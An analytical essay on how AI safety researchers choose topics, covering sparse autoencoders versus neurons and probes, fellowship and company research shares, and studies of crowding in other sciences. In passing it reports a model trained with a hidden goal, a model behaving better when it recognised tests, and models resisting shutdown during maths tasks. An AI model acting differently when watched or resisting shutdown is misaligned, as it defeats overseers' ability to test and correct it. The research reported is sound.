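|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing the model's knowledge | 0.72 | 0.73 |

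In one of the "partly random" versions, each feature could still turn up to 37 degrees from its random starting direction, which leaves room for a good deal of learning in a space with thousands of dimensions.

### What SAEs were still good for

Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher, objected that the probing experiments didn't test how well SAEs split a model's activity into meaningful concepts. An SAE could do this perfectly and still not make a better classifier, because a good classifier may not need to rely on only a few concepts. Marks also argued that when a simple method beats SAEs without explaining anything about the model, people should doubt interpretability in general more. The DeepMind researchers replied that if SAEs are supposed to be practical tools, failing at a practical task has to count against them.

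Linear probes have a limitation that these tests didn't measure. Somebody has to know what to look for and collect labelled examples of it, whereas an SAE can turn up things nobody thought to look for. In an auditing game, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, and SAEs helped others discover it. But searching the training data by meaning also worked well, because some documents revealed the goal. SAEs have also revealed internal signals for whether a model knows facts about a particular person or thing.

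The DeepMind team had one success of this kind. Using SAE probes, they found that the harmful and harmless prompts in their training data differed in irrelevant ways, such as whether they ended in brackets, so they cleaned up the data before running the comparison. This slightly favoured the linear probes, which might otherwise have learned to detect the brackets. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could catch such flaws too.

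Anthropic kept using SAEs, and its *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls them "a valuable tool" for describing behaviours that matter for safety. Its researchers typically take a conversation in which a model behaved worryingly, look for important active features, and use those to search other conversations. This is slow because even a short conversation can activate thousands of features, many of them about grammar or particular words. One remedy is to average the activations over a whole turn before training the SAE. A language model judge preferred these averaged features as complete descriptions of a turn 77% of the time, but they were worse for picking out that turn from ten (74% against 95%).

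Anthropic invented much of this method, so its praise is weak evidence, but its researchers had other tools and still found SAEs worth the effort. Those researchers also don't depend on SAEs. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) audit models with a newer technique that identifies the concepts a model is ready to put into words.

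### The return to neurons

The case for SAEs had always rested partly on comparisons in which neurons did badly, but those comparisons turned out to be unfair. In a language model, each block of neurons produces activations, which the network then mixes together to form the block's output. Earlier comparisons had used this mixed output to represent neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead used the activations themselves to find circuits, the small sets of components that produce a particular behaviour, such as choosing "are" over "is" after a plural subject. These circuits were about 100 times smaller than those found using the mixed output.

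A better method for estimating each component's influence closed the rest of the gap with SAEs. About 200 neurons were then enough to reproduce almost all of the model's choice of verb. This is a simple grammatical task, and most behaviours that worry safety researchers are more complicated. But SAE researchers had used the same benchmark, so it was unlikely to favour neurons.

Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), arguing that researchers had misread the original evidence for superposition, which he had helped produce. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found a circuit in an image model where a car detector seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, and they interpreted this as the network storing the car across those neurons. Cammarata now says that nothing later in the network reads the car back out, and that he never saw a second example. When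 he retrained a version of the same image model with more modern design choices, at least 99% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret.

Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in a modern language model have one main job, counting their positive and negative activations separately, and that another 7% have two related jobs. In 2023, *Towards Monosemanticity* had given its median neuron an interpretability score of zero out of 14, and a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Some of the improvement probably comes from better tools and some from newer models, so the old figures may have been roughly right for what people could see at the time. The 90% figure also depends on how strictly one defines "one job", and Cammarata calls the whole argument a working hypothesis.

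A neuron that fires for unrelated inputs can still have a simple effect on a model's output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written in an Anthropic fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron that fires for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and John the Evangelist. It is polysemantic judged by its inputs, but in both cases it makes the model more likely to produce the word "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

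Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, provide measurements to go with Cammarata's essay. They switched off the weakest 92% of the neuron activations they studied in one large model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, replied that this model wasn't representative. Across 23 models, bigger ones needed a smaller share of their neurons, but a larger number of them, to stay within the same error. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about 286,000 for each word or part of a word, against 14,000 for the smallest, so a person who understood each neuron might still be unable to follow that many working together.

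Both sides may be partly right about superposition. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests that it occurs in the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to, but not in the neurons. Anthropic's 2024 SAEs and those in DeepMind's test both worked on the residual stream, which has no neurons of its own to inspect. The return to neurons therefore weakens the original 2023 argument more than it weakens the case for those later uses.

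Neurons have also failed the test that SAEs failed. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The advantage of neurons is that they come with the model, whereas an SAE takes a lot of computing power to train. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found a single direction that made a model do four different tasks, depending on how strongly he applied it. This is a problem for much of this work because it suggests that an SAE feature or a probe's direction does not necessarily correspond to one concept.

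### DeepMind's pragmatic turn

In late 2025 the DeepMind team gave up its ambition of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. It now recommends starting from a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, choosing a proxy task for it, and trying the simplest methods first. The team said that in the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* it had learned little about how promising SAEs were, and that it would have learned faster by testing them on proxy tasks than by improving their reconstructions.

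Its main example was Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had apparently stopped misbehaving in safety tests, but it had also become much better at recognising that it was in a test. When researchers subtracted a direction in its activations associated with this awareness, the rate of misbehaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. Directions from SAEs did no better than one found by simpler means. The audit was an example of the practical success in AI safety that interpretability had still lacked a few months earlier, according to *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* by Potts (2025), a Stanford linguist who likes the field.

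Critics replied that tests like these favour shallow work. According to *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, researchers who study a model's internals have to do extra work and then compete with methods that ignore those internals. Projects survive if they outperform those methods, whether or not they produce any understanding. Leo Gao, in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, argues that full understanding is still worth pursuing because it makes it much easier to tell what is going on in a model, and that researchers are making progress towards it. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* accepts the pragmatists' demand to check ideas against a model's real behaviour, but argues that both camps are missing something.

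The DeepMind team agrees that some researchers should do basic science, but it expects too many to choose it because they enjoy it. It suggests that those who choose it check every couple of weeks whether they are making progress.

The history of SAEs supports each side on a different point. SAE researchers spent a long time improving a metric without finding out whether the method was useful, and a poor proxy task could mislead pragmatists in the same way. A pragmatist in 2023 would also have had good reason to drop neurons, which did badly on the tests of the time but now look much better. But Arora and colleagues revived the case for neurons by competing on a standard benchmark, the kind of work pragmatists ask for.

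### Did hype distort the field?

Research did concentrate on SAEs. Arora and colleagues call the family of methods that includes them a dominant approach, and DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on SAEs. In late 2025, months after DeepMind's team had cut back, Arb Research still counted 50 to 100 full-time researchers working on sparse coding.

It is less clear that researchers worked on SAEs because of the attention SAEs were getting. The first wave had good reasons. In 2023 neurons looked hopeless to interpret and SAE features looked much better, and the method then worked on a commercial model. Hype better explains the work of late 2024, when free SAEs and a score that was easy to improve made the next paper easy to write, even though nobody had shown how much the score mattered. One long-standing critic of the agenda blamed the community's reverence for a prominent researcher. But several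 people who published the damaging results had worked on SAEs themselves, and DeepMind's team cut back when its own evidence turned against them. People who were only following a fashion would have been more likely to leave when others did.

The best alternative was to do the same research in a different order. Linear probes already existed in 2023, so researchers could have compared SAEs with them before spending a year on better reconstructions. The move away from neurons is harder to fault, because much of the later evidence for neurons relied on newer models and on AI agents that could run experiments and describe thousands of neurons. Still, one of the two changes that Arora and colleagues made, measuring the neurons before the network mixes them, needed no new technology.

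The field corrected its view of SAEs fairly quickly. DeepMind published its negative results 17 months after *Towards Monosemanticity* and ten months after the work on Claude 3 Sonnet. Other corrections took longer. Bricken and colleagues compared trained and random networks in 2023, and their one-layer model passed the test. Heap and colleagues didn't report weaker results for larger models until 2025. It took more than two years for researchers to compare SAEs fairly with neurons.

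If 50 to 100 people worked on SAEs for those 17 months, they spent roughly 70 to 140 researcher-years on them. This is a guess, since nobody counted SAE researchers in 2024. Much of that work wasn't wasted, because it produced software, trained people and gave Anthropic a tool that it still uses. The loss is whatever those researchers would otherwise have found, and linear probes are the most likely example. The DeepMind team had included probes only as a baseline for the SAEs, but was surprised by how well they detected harmful requests and thought that companies could already use them to monitor their most advanced models cheaply.

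## How does attention reach a researcher's choice of topic?

Attention influences a researcher's choice of topic indirectly, by changing which work gets people hired, which topics have good tutorials, which mentors have openings, and what AI companies want from safety research. Few researchers would say they chose a topic because it was fashionable. Outsiders can count records from fellowships and companies, but the evidence for the other channels is mostly testimony, often from people with their own research agendas to defend.

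### Selection by visible output

A topic can become crowded without anyone choosing it for its popularity if people who try it are more likely to stay in the field than people who try something else. John Wentworth, who prefers theoretical approaches to alignment, argues in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) that this has happened in AI safety.

He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob, who leave university with computer science degrees and each get a short grant or a training place. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when people can't trust the evidence they would use to check its answer. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate between models. He soon has small but tangible results, so he continues and funders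 keep paying him.

When this happens across a whole field, most researchers end up working on easy problems, whether or not those problems matter. Everyone in the story behaves sensibly, including the funders, who can see that Bob is producing something but can hardly measure whether it helps humanity survive. Wentworth concedes that the easy problems could be the right ones, but he assumes they mostly aren't and refers readers to earlier writing for the argument.

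Wentworth's second explanation is psychological. Another newcomer, Carol, realises that a model could tamper with the sensors people use to judge its behaviour, leaving them with no reliable feedback. She wonders for a few seconds whether anyone could solve the problem without that feedback, sees no way to begin, and goes back to something easier. Afterwards, she might justify the switch by saying that the simpler version is a useful step, or that near-term AI will solve the rest. Wentworth thinks people with roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc are less prone to this because they can see ways into the hard problems. He blames the pattern on the field's recruiting through effective altruism student clubs. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources.

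One reviewer on the forum where the essay appeared replied that much of what Wentworth calls searching under the streetlight is good prioritisation. Solving an easier version of a problem often teaches people how to approach the full one, and researchers can waste years on a hard problem after they have stopped making progress on it. Alice's departure may be an example of the field working as it should. People who think the field avoids its core problems also disagree about which problems those are.

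Another reviewer disliked the "armchair psychologizing" about why opponents fail to agree. The complaint is fair for Carol, since nobody can observe her flinch, but it doesn't apply to Alice and Bob, whose story assumes nothing about what anyone is thinking. Leo Gao pointed out that bad incentives produce a lot of poor work in many fields, while a few people do good work anyway. If so, the selection argument could be right even if AI safety is no worse than other sciences.

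There is some evidence that newcomers feel the pressure to produce visible results. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (Drew, Kidd and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the 63 scholars in MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with senior researchers for about ten weeks. At the end of the programme, more than 60% named their publication record as an obstacle to a career in AI safety, making it the most common obstacle. That share had fallen during the programme, whereas it had risen during the previous one. Staff attributed this to the newer scholars aiming more deliberately at publishable projects and switching direction less often.

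In a January 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, said that a place at MATS looks good on a CV but often isn't enough to get a job unless it leads to a strong paper or product.

So visible output helps people stay in the field, and the selection argument depends on this. It is less clear whether this pushes out people who choose harder problems. To test that directly, independent researchers could rate the difficulty of newcomers' projects at the start, then check a few years later who was still in the field.

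The same survey counts somewhat against Wentworth's account of recruitment. That winter, 28% of the scholars had or were working towards a doctorate, and another 30% had or were working towards a master's degree. Most had less training than a physics postdoc, but they weren't mainly undergraduates from student clubs.

### What it costs to start

Some topics attract newcomers because they are pleasant to work on and take few resources to start. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in July 2025, Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, said that his field was probably too popular relative to other alignment research.

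Nanda gave three reasons. It is "an enormous nerd snipe", meaning a puzzle so absorbing that technical people can't leave it alone, and many of them like the idea of understanding an alien mind. It has better teaching materials than newer areas, including the ARENA tutorials and his own guides. And it needs less computing power than most machine learning research, because people can study models that others have already trained. He tells beginners to start with two-week projects, and says that the basics of linear algebra and good intuition matter more than advanced mathematics. These projects are what Fujimura meant by doable problems, and one person with a laptop can carry them out.

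Nanda's opinion carries some weight because he is arguing against his own field's interest. He is also part of the cause, since he wrote many of the field's guides and trained many of its people. But he was giving his impression and had no survey of why people chose interpretability.

None of his reasons depends on hype. A beautiful problem that is easy to start on would draw people even without press coverage. Attention adds to the draw by making the problem even easier to start on, as it did for oncogenes. Tutorials can also keep people working on a topic after its best problems are gone. Nanda told Wiblin that some people still do work that was popular three years earlier, such as interpreting how networks solve small algorithmic tasks, which he no longer considers very productive. By contrast, he said, newcomers had fewer ways into AI control or into work on model organisms, which are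 models that researchers train to misbehave so they can study the misbehavior.

Nanda still wants more people to join interpretability. He thinks AI safety is far too small for its importance, so even its most crowded part has plenty left to do. This is a reason to bring more people into AI safety, but it doesn't help someone already in the field choose between topics. His other argument, which does help with that choice, is that people in AI safety worry too much about which topics are neglected and forget that researchers aren't interchangeable. He likes quick feedback and enjoys the problems in interpretability, and he expects he would be much less effective elsewhere. He said that somebody with no strong preference should probably choose a more neglected area.

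Newcomers can only find out which topics suit them by trying some, and they are most likely to try the ones with good tutorials. So someone who would have been excellent at control research may never find out.

### Fellowships and first topics

A newcomer at a fellowship usually gets a topic from a mentor. MATS picks its mentors first and then selects fellows to suit them, because it considers mentors the best judges of who can contribute to their projects. Some mentors leave little choice of subject. One current stream (a mentor or group of mentors and their fellows) tells applicants that it will set the project's direction and let them decide how to carry it out. Anthropic's stream pitches projects to its fellows, who may also pitch their own.

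For many scholars, the programme also determined whether they worked on AI safety at all. When scholars in the 2023–24 group were asked what they would otherwise have done that winter, only 37% said alignment research, and most of those would have had no mentor. Another 21% expected to be doing unrelated work at a technology company.

The organisers knew that this gave them influence. Drew and colleagues noted that MATS had about 60 scholars in a field of about 500 technical researchers, so backing too many mentors of one kind might steer the field by accident. The programme has since grown, with 120 fellows planned for summer 2026 and three fellowships a year from that autumn. If each takes 120 people, MATS will train about 360 a year, more than half the number who worked full-time on technical safety in 2025. Some of them will work on policy, and not all will stay in the field.

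In the winter of 2023–24, 52% of the scholars' final talks were about interpretability, and 37% were about mechanistic interpretability in particular. The organisers thought that this was too much and planned to move places to evaluations, scalable oversight and control. Two years later, Kidd gave The Cognitive Revolution these approximate shares for the current programme:

| Topic | Share of MATS, January 2026 |
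|---|---|
| Evaluations | 27% |
| Interpretability | 26% |
| Oversight and control | 18% |
| Agency, including agent foundations and cooperation between AI systems | 12% |
| Governance | 10% |
| Security | 9% |

The two sets of figures may not measure the same thing, since the earlier one is a share of talks, but interpretability's share seems to have roughly halved over two years while the yearly number of mechanistic interpretability papers on arXiv rose fivefold. A training programme can steer participants away from a popular topic if its organisers want to.

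MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, an unsigned analysis of the summer 2026 applications, shows how many people wanted each kind of place. It leaves out Nanda's stream, which selects its own fellows.

| Topic | Streams | People who applied to at least one | Applicants per stream | Share that a mentor ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 8 | 604 | 76 | 6.8% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 11 | 699 | 64 | 8.6% |
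| Control and oversight | 13 | 627 | 48 | 9.4% |

Interpretability had the fewest applicants in total but the most per stream. Its places were scarce mainly because it had fewer streams.

The totals also suggest that newcomers are more flexible than Nanda's account implies. Only about 600 people reached the last stage of the empirical track, which covers most of these streams. Many of them must therefore have applied to mentors in two or three topics, and their first topic depended largely on who accepted them. These simple counts are more reliable than the rest of the analysis, whose summary contradicts its table on how AI control mentors weigh mathematical skill.

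If mentors determine the topics, it matters who chooses the mentors. According to Kidd, MATS relies mainly on ratings from a committee of 20 to 40 senior researchers and heads of organisations. It then adds some mentors for variety, because the organisers suspect the committee has biases. The committee has tended to rate governance researchers low even though it includes several of them, and governance's share has stayed about the same for two years. Kidd thinks good governance research is harder to do and its next steps are harder to see. That may be true, but one would also expect low ratings if the committee, like the funders in the story of Alice and Bob, found visible progress easier to reward.

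MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* lists 37 streams in the empirical track for winter 2027 and six in the theory track, four of which are also listed as empirical. Theorists are scarce and only working theorists can mentor newcomers, so the gap doesn't prove a bias against theory. But the same constraint makes it hard for a small agenda to grow through fellowships, however good it is. MATS now also gives each fellow $8,000 a month for computing, which should make interpretability's lower cost less of an advantage.

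Fellowships can also encourage imitation. A reader commenting on *What just happened?* (2026), an essay by the former OpenAI researcher Richard Ngo, thought that many junior researchers took up AI control without knowing why Redwood Research, a nonprofit that did much to develop the agenda, had worked on it. Redwood's reasons depended on a detailed view of how AI would develop, and the reader thought that the junior researchers who didn't know them more or less wasted their time. In the reader's view, small grants and training programmes made this worse by pushing people to start building in their first week, when they might have done better to spend six weeks reading. This is one person's impression, but it is a clearer case of following the crowd than anything in the application figures.

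### What companies work on

AI companies employ many safety researchers and decide what those people work on. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, collected the relevant papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They gathered papers from the companies' websites and from arXiv, counted an arXiv paper if its first author worked at one of the three, and gave each paper a single topic. This produced 80 papers:

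| Topic | Papers |
|---|---|
| Improving human feedback, including RLHF | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | 9 |
| Power-seeking | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Safety by design, such as formal proofs of behaviour | 2 |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | 2 |
| Model organisms | 1 |
| Risks from several AI systems interacting | 0 |
| Controlling untrusted AI | 0 |

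They also looked at whether each kind of research could improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. Better human feedback does well on these measures, because it makes chatbots more helpful and stops them from insulting people.

Commercial interest explains the top row well but isn't needed to explain the second. Mechanistic interpretability made up 24% of the companies' papers, compared with 37% of the talks at MATS in winter 2023–24, and the MATS scholars had no products to sell. The companies stood out for their work on human feedback.

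The count includes only published papers, which probably raises interpretability's share, since a company can usually publish interpretability research without helping anyone attack its models. The count also misses some of the safety research that is most useful to the companies. The head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team wrote in the comments on Ngo's essay that the team publishes less than it used to, partly because some of its research makes models more valuable, and publishing it would mean arguing with colleagues who want to stay ahead of competitors.

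Delaney and colleagues predicted that companies would gain little new reason to work on three of the neglected topics (model organisms, interacting AI systems and safety by design), and that these might progress slowly without outside money. They left control off that list, although the companies had published nothing on it. Kidd says that many of the big companies are now pursuing control. The prediction about model organisms looks less accurate, because Anthropic now offers MATS fellows projects on them. Companies' interests evidently change faster than a 2024 analysis of their incentives could predict.

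These choices also affect people outside the companies, because newcomers prepare for the jobs that exist. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling in size each year.

### When safety research improves the product

Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, argues that company researchers gradually broadened the word "alignment" to include work that made AI more capable, and that the rest of the field let them.

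Ngo's history begins around 2018, when several researchers had ideas, such as debate, for supervising AI systems that were better than people at the task being supervised. These researchers instead worked on RLHF, which they described as a first step, and Ngo says they mostly never took the next one. At OpenAI, he heard a colleague argue that WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet, was an alignment project because being able to look things up should make a model more honest. ChatGPT later reused much of WebGPT's code. Anthropic's first paper presented a general-purpose assistant as a way to study alignment, but the company's researchers had to build the assistant before they had anything to align. Ngo thinks that someone who cared only about making AI more powerful would have done much the same work.

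Ngo argues that a loose definition of alignment lets people take prestigious jobs close to the most powerful models and still think of themselves as working on safety. He includes himself, and says prestige was a large part of why he joined OpenAI. He sees the same problem in two currently popular topics. One is overseeing tasks whose answers are hard to check, which could also supply training data for better models. The other is using AI to automate alignment research, which he expects to speed up AI research in general.

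People who turn such work down get little credit for it. A member of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague commented that in early 2023 the group discussed several ways to make language models more capable, but wrote none of them up and went back to studying the theory of agents. For the next few years it had trouble keeping staff and raising money, although its funding improved in 2026. The commenter thought the group would probably have become larger and better known if it had pursued those ideas.

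Ngo's evidence is strongest where he can quote the papers' stated aims. Much of the rest is his memory or his interpretation of other people's motives, and outsiders can't check either. After seeing more evidence, he withdrew one accusation about the release of an influential paper on how models improve with scale.

The companies' case for studying current models starts from the same Anthropic paper, which argued that researchers used to have a good excuse for working on toy problems or theory, because no general and capable AI existed to test, and that large language models had removed that excuse. The head of Anthropic's oversight team similarly argues that if researchers had skipped RLHF and gone straight to debate, they couldn't have told whether good results came from the debate or just from the human ratings used along the way. He also says that many of the most visible faults in AI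 products are alignment faults, so real progress on alignment will almost inevitably make those products sell better. If he is right, commercial success is weak evidence that the safety aim was insincere.

Kidd, who works outside the companies, supports part of this. He told The Cognitive Revolution that experiments on debate became interesting only once models could argue well, and that the research on control could not have happened with smaller models. He also said that people outside the companies do excellent interpretability research on freely available models that lag behind the best. His examples are a good reason to study capable models once they exist, but much weaker support for the idea that safety researchers need to help build the next one.

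The two sides disagree most about results. The Anthropic researcher thinks things could have gone much worse, since today's models could do a lot of damage but mostly don't, and people can read much of their reasoning. Ngo replies that many of the things that went well were luck. He doesn't think anyone can reliably work out what would have happened without this research, so he bases his argument on how people behaved and asks them to state in advance what would change their minds.

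### Public events

ChatGPT came out shortly before the surge in safety papers and is the obvious candidate for a public event that changed what people worked on. Kidd remembers the first MATS groups, which began a year before ChatGPT, as having less direction than later ones. He says safety research really got going after the release, though he adds that the release wasn't the only cause.

According to Ngo, little about ChatGPT was scientifically new. OpenAI had already combined a question-and-answer format with RLHF in WebGPT, and a member of the team described ChatGPT to him as "WebGPT minus the Web". If researchers had been responding only to new methods, and not to attention, more of them should have changed topics earlier. But the later shift could reflect ChatGPT's fame, easy access to a working chatbot, or both.

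The influence of widely reported experiments is even harder to trace, but Nanda described one case to Wiblin. Palisade Research had reported that some models resisted being shut down while solving maths problems. Nanda was worried enough to start a project on it, although his manager thought it was boring. His colleague Senthooran Rajamanoharan read the models' written reasoning and found that they were confused about their instructions. They had been told to finish the problems, and a shutdown would prevent that. When he told them that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing, they stopped resisting.

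The team chose its next topic because of a striking result, and this was probably a good use of its time. The project needed no advanced tools. Nanda also wanted decision-makers to know which alarming demonstrations they could discount, so that they would believe his team about the others.

Kidd argues that demonstrations of models deceiving their users also persuade policymakers to act and give them something specific to regulate. If he is right, this work is valuable partly because it attracts public attention, and a researcher may be right to choose an experiment because it will make the news. But the shutdown result would have been a poor basis for a law, because its explanation turned out to be so ordinary.

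## What do studies of other sciences show about crowding into popular topics?

Most of the evidence about how AI safety researchers choose topics is testimony or small counts, but biology and chemistry have much longer records. Sociologists, economists and biologists have used millions of papers to measure which topics scientists choose or neglect and what happens to new ideas as a field grows. They mostly find that scientists crowd into familiar topics. They have found it much harder to show that a different spread of effort would have produced better science.

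Much of this crowding has little to do with hype. A biologist who spends twenty years on a famous protein isn't following a fashion, even if the protein was fashionable when she started. Still, these studies show how strongly scientists prefer topics that already have attention, and that preference could keep a topic crowded long after the excitement fades.

### How cautious are scientists?

Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013) treated biomedical chemistry as a network of chemicals in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, a draft of a paper that the *American Sociological Review* published in 2015. They linked two chemicals whenever the same paper dealt with both. They built the network from about 6.5 million abstracts in MEDLINE, the US National Library of Medicine's index of medical research, and focused on 1983 to 2008. They sorted every link in every paper by whether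 it repeated a known link, joined two known chemicals for the first time, or brought in a chemical that was new to the network.

Repeats made up 85.8% of the links, new pairings 12.4% and new chemicals 1.8%. These shares barely moved in 25 years, although the number of untried pairings for every known one rose from 22 in 1983 to 188 in 2008. Most untried pairings are surely pointless, since two chemicals picked at random seldom have anything to do with each other. Foster and colleagues accept this, but argue that scientists responding to new opportunities would have changed their mix of projects at least somewhat.

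They also asked whether caution pays. Papers that only repeated known links received 8.38 citations on average, papers with a new pairing 11.00, and papers with a new chemical 12.90. But riskier projects fail more often, and a failed project usually earns no citations at all. A scientist who cares only about citations should multiply the average by the chance of success, and will find the three kinds of project equally attractive when:

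8.38 × p(repeat) = 11.00 × p(new pairing) = 12.90 × p(new chemical)

If 80% of repeat projects end in a publication, new pairings are worth trying only when at least 61% succeed, and new chemicals only when at least 52% do. Foster and colleagues thought the real success rates for this riskier work were probably lower, which would make repetition the better career choice. They couldn't check this because failed projects don't produce papers. They measured the extra citations that risky work receives, but only assumed that these are too few to make up for the risk.

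Winners of 137 scientific prizes had introduced new chemicals more often than the typical author. Foster and colleagues suggest that the hope of such recognition explains why anyone takes on riskier projects. But prize committees only see the risky projects that succeeded, so the winners' records are little guide to how the average risky project turns out.

Research choices that are safe for a career may still be wasteful for the field. Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues (2015) tested this by simulation in *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery*. They described a research strategy with a few parameters, such as how strongly scientists prefer chemicals that already have many links, and found the values that best fit three decades of papers and patents. Then they simulated thousands of other strategies on a sample of the same network. A strategy counted as more efficient if it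 took fewer experiments to uncover a given share of the links known today.

The strategy that real scientists followed worked well at first, because experiments around a few important molecules turn up a lot when little is known. It became inefficient once most of the links near those molecules had been found. According to UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015), the best simulated strategies took more risks and looked for more distant connections as the network of known links filled in, while real scientists grew more cautious. Discovery also went faster when the simulated scientists published their failures, since others could then avoid repeating them.

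Of the large studies, this simulation comes closest to showing that a better allocation was available. But its measure of discovery is crude. As the science writer Philip Ball points out in *Scientists are playing it too safe when choosing topics for investigation*, a chemist can work out how a known drug acts, which is very useful, without adding any link to the network. The simulation also counts a link between two obscure compounds the same as one that leads to a treatment. And it counts only links that real scientists found and published, so an adventurous strategy gets no credit for connections that nobody has looked for yet. Rzhetsky and colleagues also picked the winning strategies with hindsight, by comparing how they performed on a network whose contents were already known.

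Other studies suggest that scientists make more sensible choices. *Exploit or Explore?* examined how large, publicly funded structural biology laboratories divided their resources, and estimated that they explored extensively. In simulations where the laboratories stopped exploring, they produced substantially less work and received fewer citations. Laboratories of that size can survive failures that might end a new professor's career, so the result may not hold for science in general.

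*On the Growth of Scientific Knowledge* (He and Zhang, 2009) covers three decades of discoveries about how the genes and proteins of baker's yeast interact. Biologists tended to study important subjects earlier, and the most connected subjects changed more often than chance would predict. Yet biologists also preferred familiar subjects to new ones, which slowed innovation. Crowding can therefore be a sign that a topic matters, even in a field where people stick too closely to what they know.

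### Why biologists ignore some genes

Genes are a good subject for studying neglect in research because biologists have a nearly complete list of them. They can count the papers on each gene and see which genes hardly anybody has studied.

Most research on human genes concerns a minority of them. In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018) tried to predict which genes get studied, using a small set of each gene's chemical, physical and biological properties and what biologists knew about related genes in laboratory organisms. They could accurately predict how many papers a gene would have, when the first one appeared, how much money the National Institutes of Health had spent on it, and whether companies had developed drugs related to it.

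This pattern of attention has more than one possible cause. Biologists may have started with the genes that were easiest to study, the "doable" ones in Fujimura's sense, and then stayed with them. A newer study, *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility*, supports part of this explanation. Little-studied genes tend to have evolved more recently and to be active at lower levels and in fewer tissues. They are also harder to study through their counterparts in other species, which is how biologists often study human genes. Evolution has preserved them less strictly too, which may mean that some of them matter less and that part of the neglect would be justified.

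Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, tried to find the point at which scientists drop little-studied genes. They looked at experiments that measure thousands of genes at once. A little-studied gene might not appear in the results, the experimenters might leave it out of their write-up, or they might report it but nobody studies it further. Earlier work had shown that little-studied genes often turn up in such experiments. Richardson and colleagues found that attention shifts to familiar genes when researchers summarise and write up their results, and that later studies don't shift it back.

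Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because by that stage the experiment has already detected the gene, though difficulty could still contribute. An author with hundreds of results has to choose a few to discuss, and may reasonably pick genes that readers will recognise and that other laboratories have the tools to study. When many authors choose this way, the less familiar genes remain little known.

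The COVID-19 pandemic brought money and people to a new problem, which could have broken this habit. Genome-wide experiments soon flagged human genes that might affect the disease. *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* found that researchers had so far ignored the flagged genes unless biologists had studied them more than other genes before the pandemic. The analysis came early, when follow-up experiments may not have had time to appear and nobody yet knew which of the genes mattered. Even so, it suggests that a rush into a field can add many researchers without widening the range of what they study.

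Researchers who connect drugs, genes and diseases also favor facts that are close at hand. *The speed of information propagation in the scientific network distorts biomedical research* found that scientists combine only a small percentage of the available facts into new discoveries, and that they do so faster when the facts are near each other in the citation network. Scientists may have tried some of the missing combinations without success. But where a fact was published seems to influence what scientists do with it, independently of how useful it is.

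### New ideas in large fields

Chu and Evans (2021) argue in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* that once a field passes a certain size, adding researchers slows its progress. One reason is that readers with too many papers to get through judge each new paper by its relation to famous ones, so authors learn to present their work as an extension of something well known. The other is that new ideas compete with each other. Chu and Evans compare a field to a pile of sand. When grains fall one at a time, a single grain occasionally starts an avalanche that reshapes the pile, but when they fall all at once, the small slides interfere with each other and none spreads far.

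They tested this on 90 million papers and 1.8 billion citations, covering 241 subjects from 1960 to 2014. One of their measures was disruption. A paper counts as disruptive if most of the later papers that cite it don't also cite the work it built on. The idea is that such a paper has replaced its predecessors, while other papers develop them. The table gives their estimates for fields of different sizes.

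| Papers published in the field that year | Share that disrupt more than they develop | Share among the most disruptive 5% of papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 27% | 3.6% |
| 100,000 | 13% | 0.6% |

The most cited papers also became harder to displace as fields grew. The ranking of the 50 most cited papers had a year-to-year correlation of 0.25 in a field with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in a field with 100,000. In electrical engineering, the top 1% of papers collected 8.6% of the citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it published 100,000.

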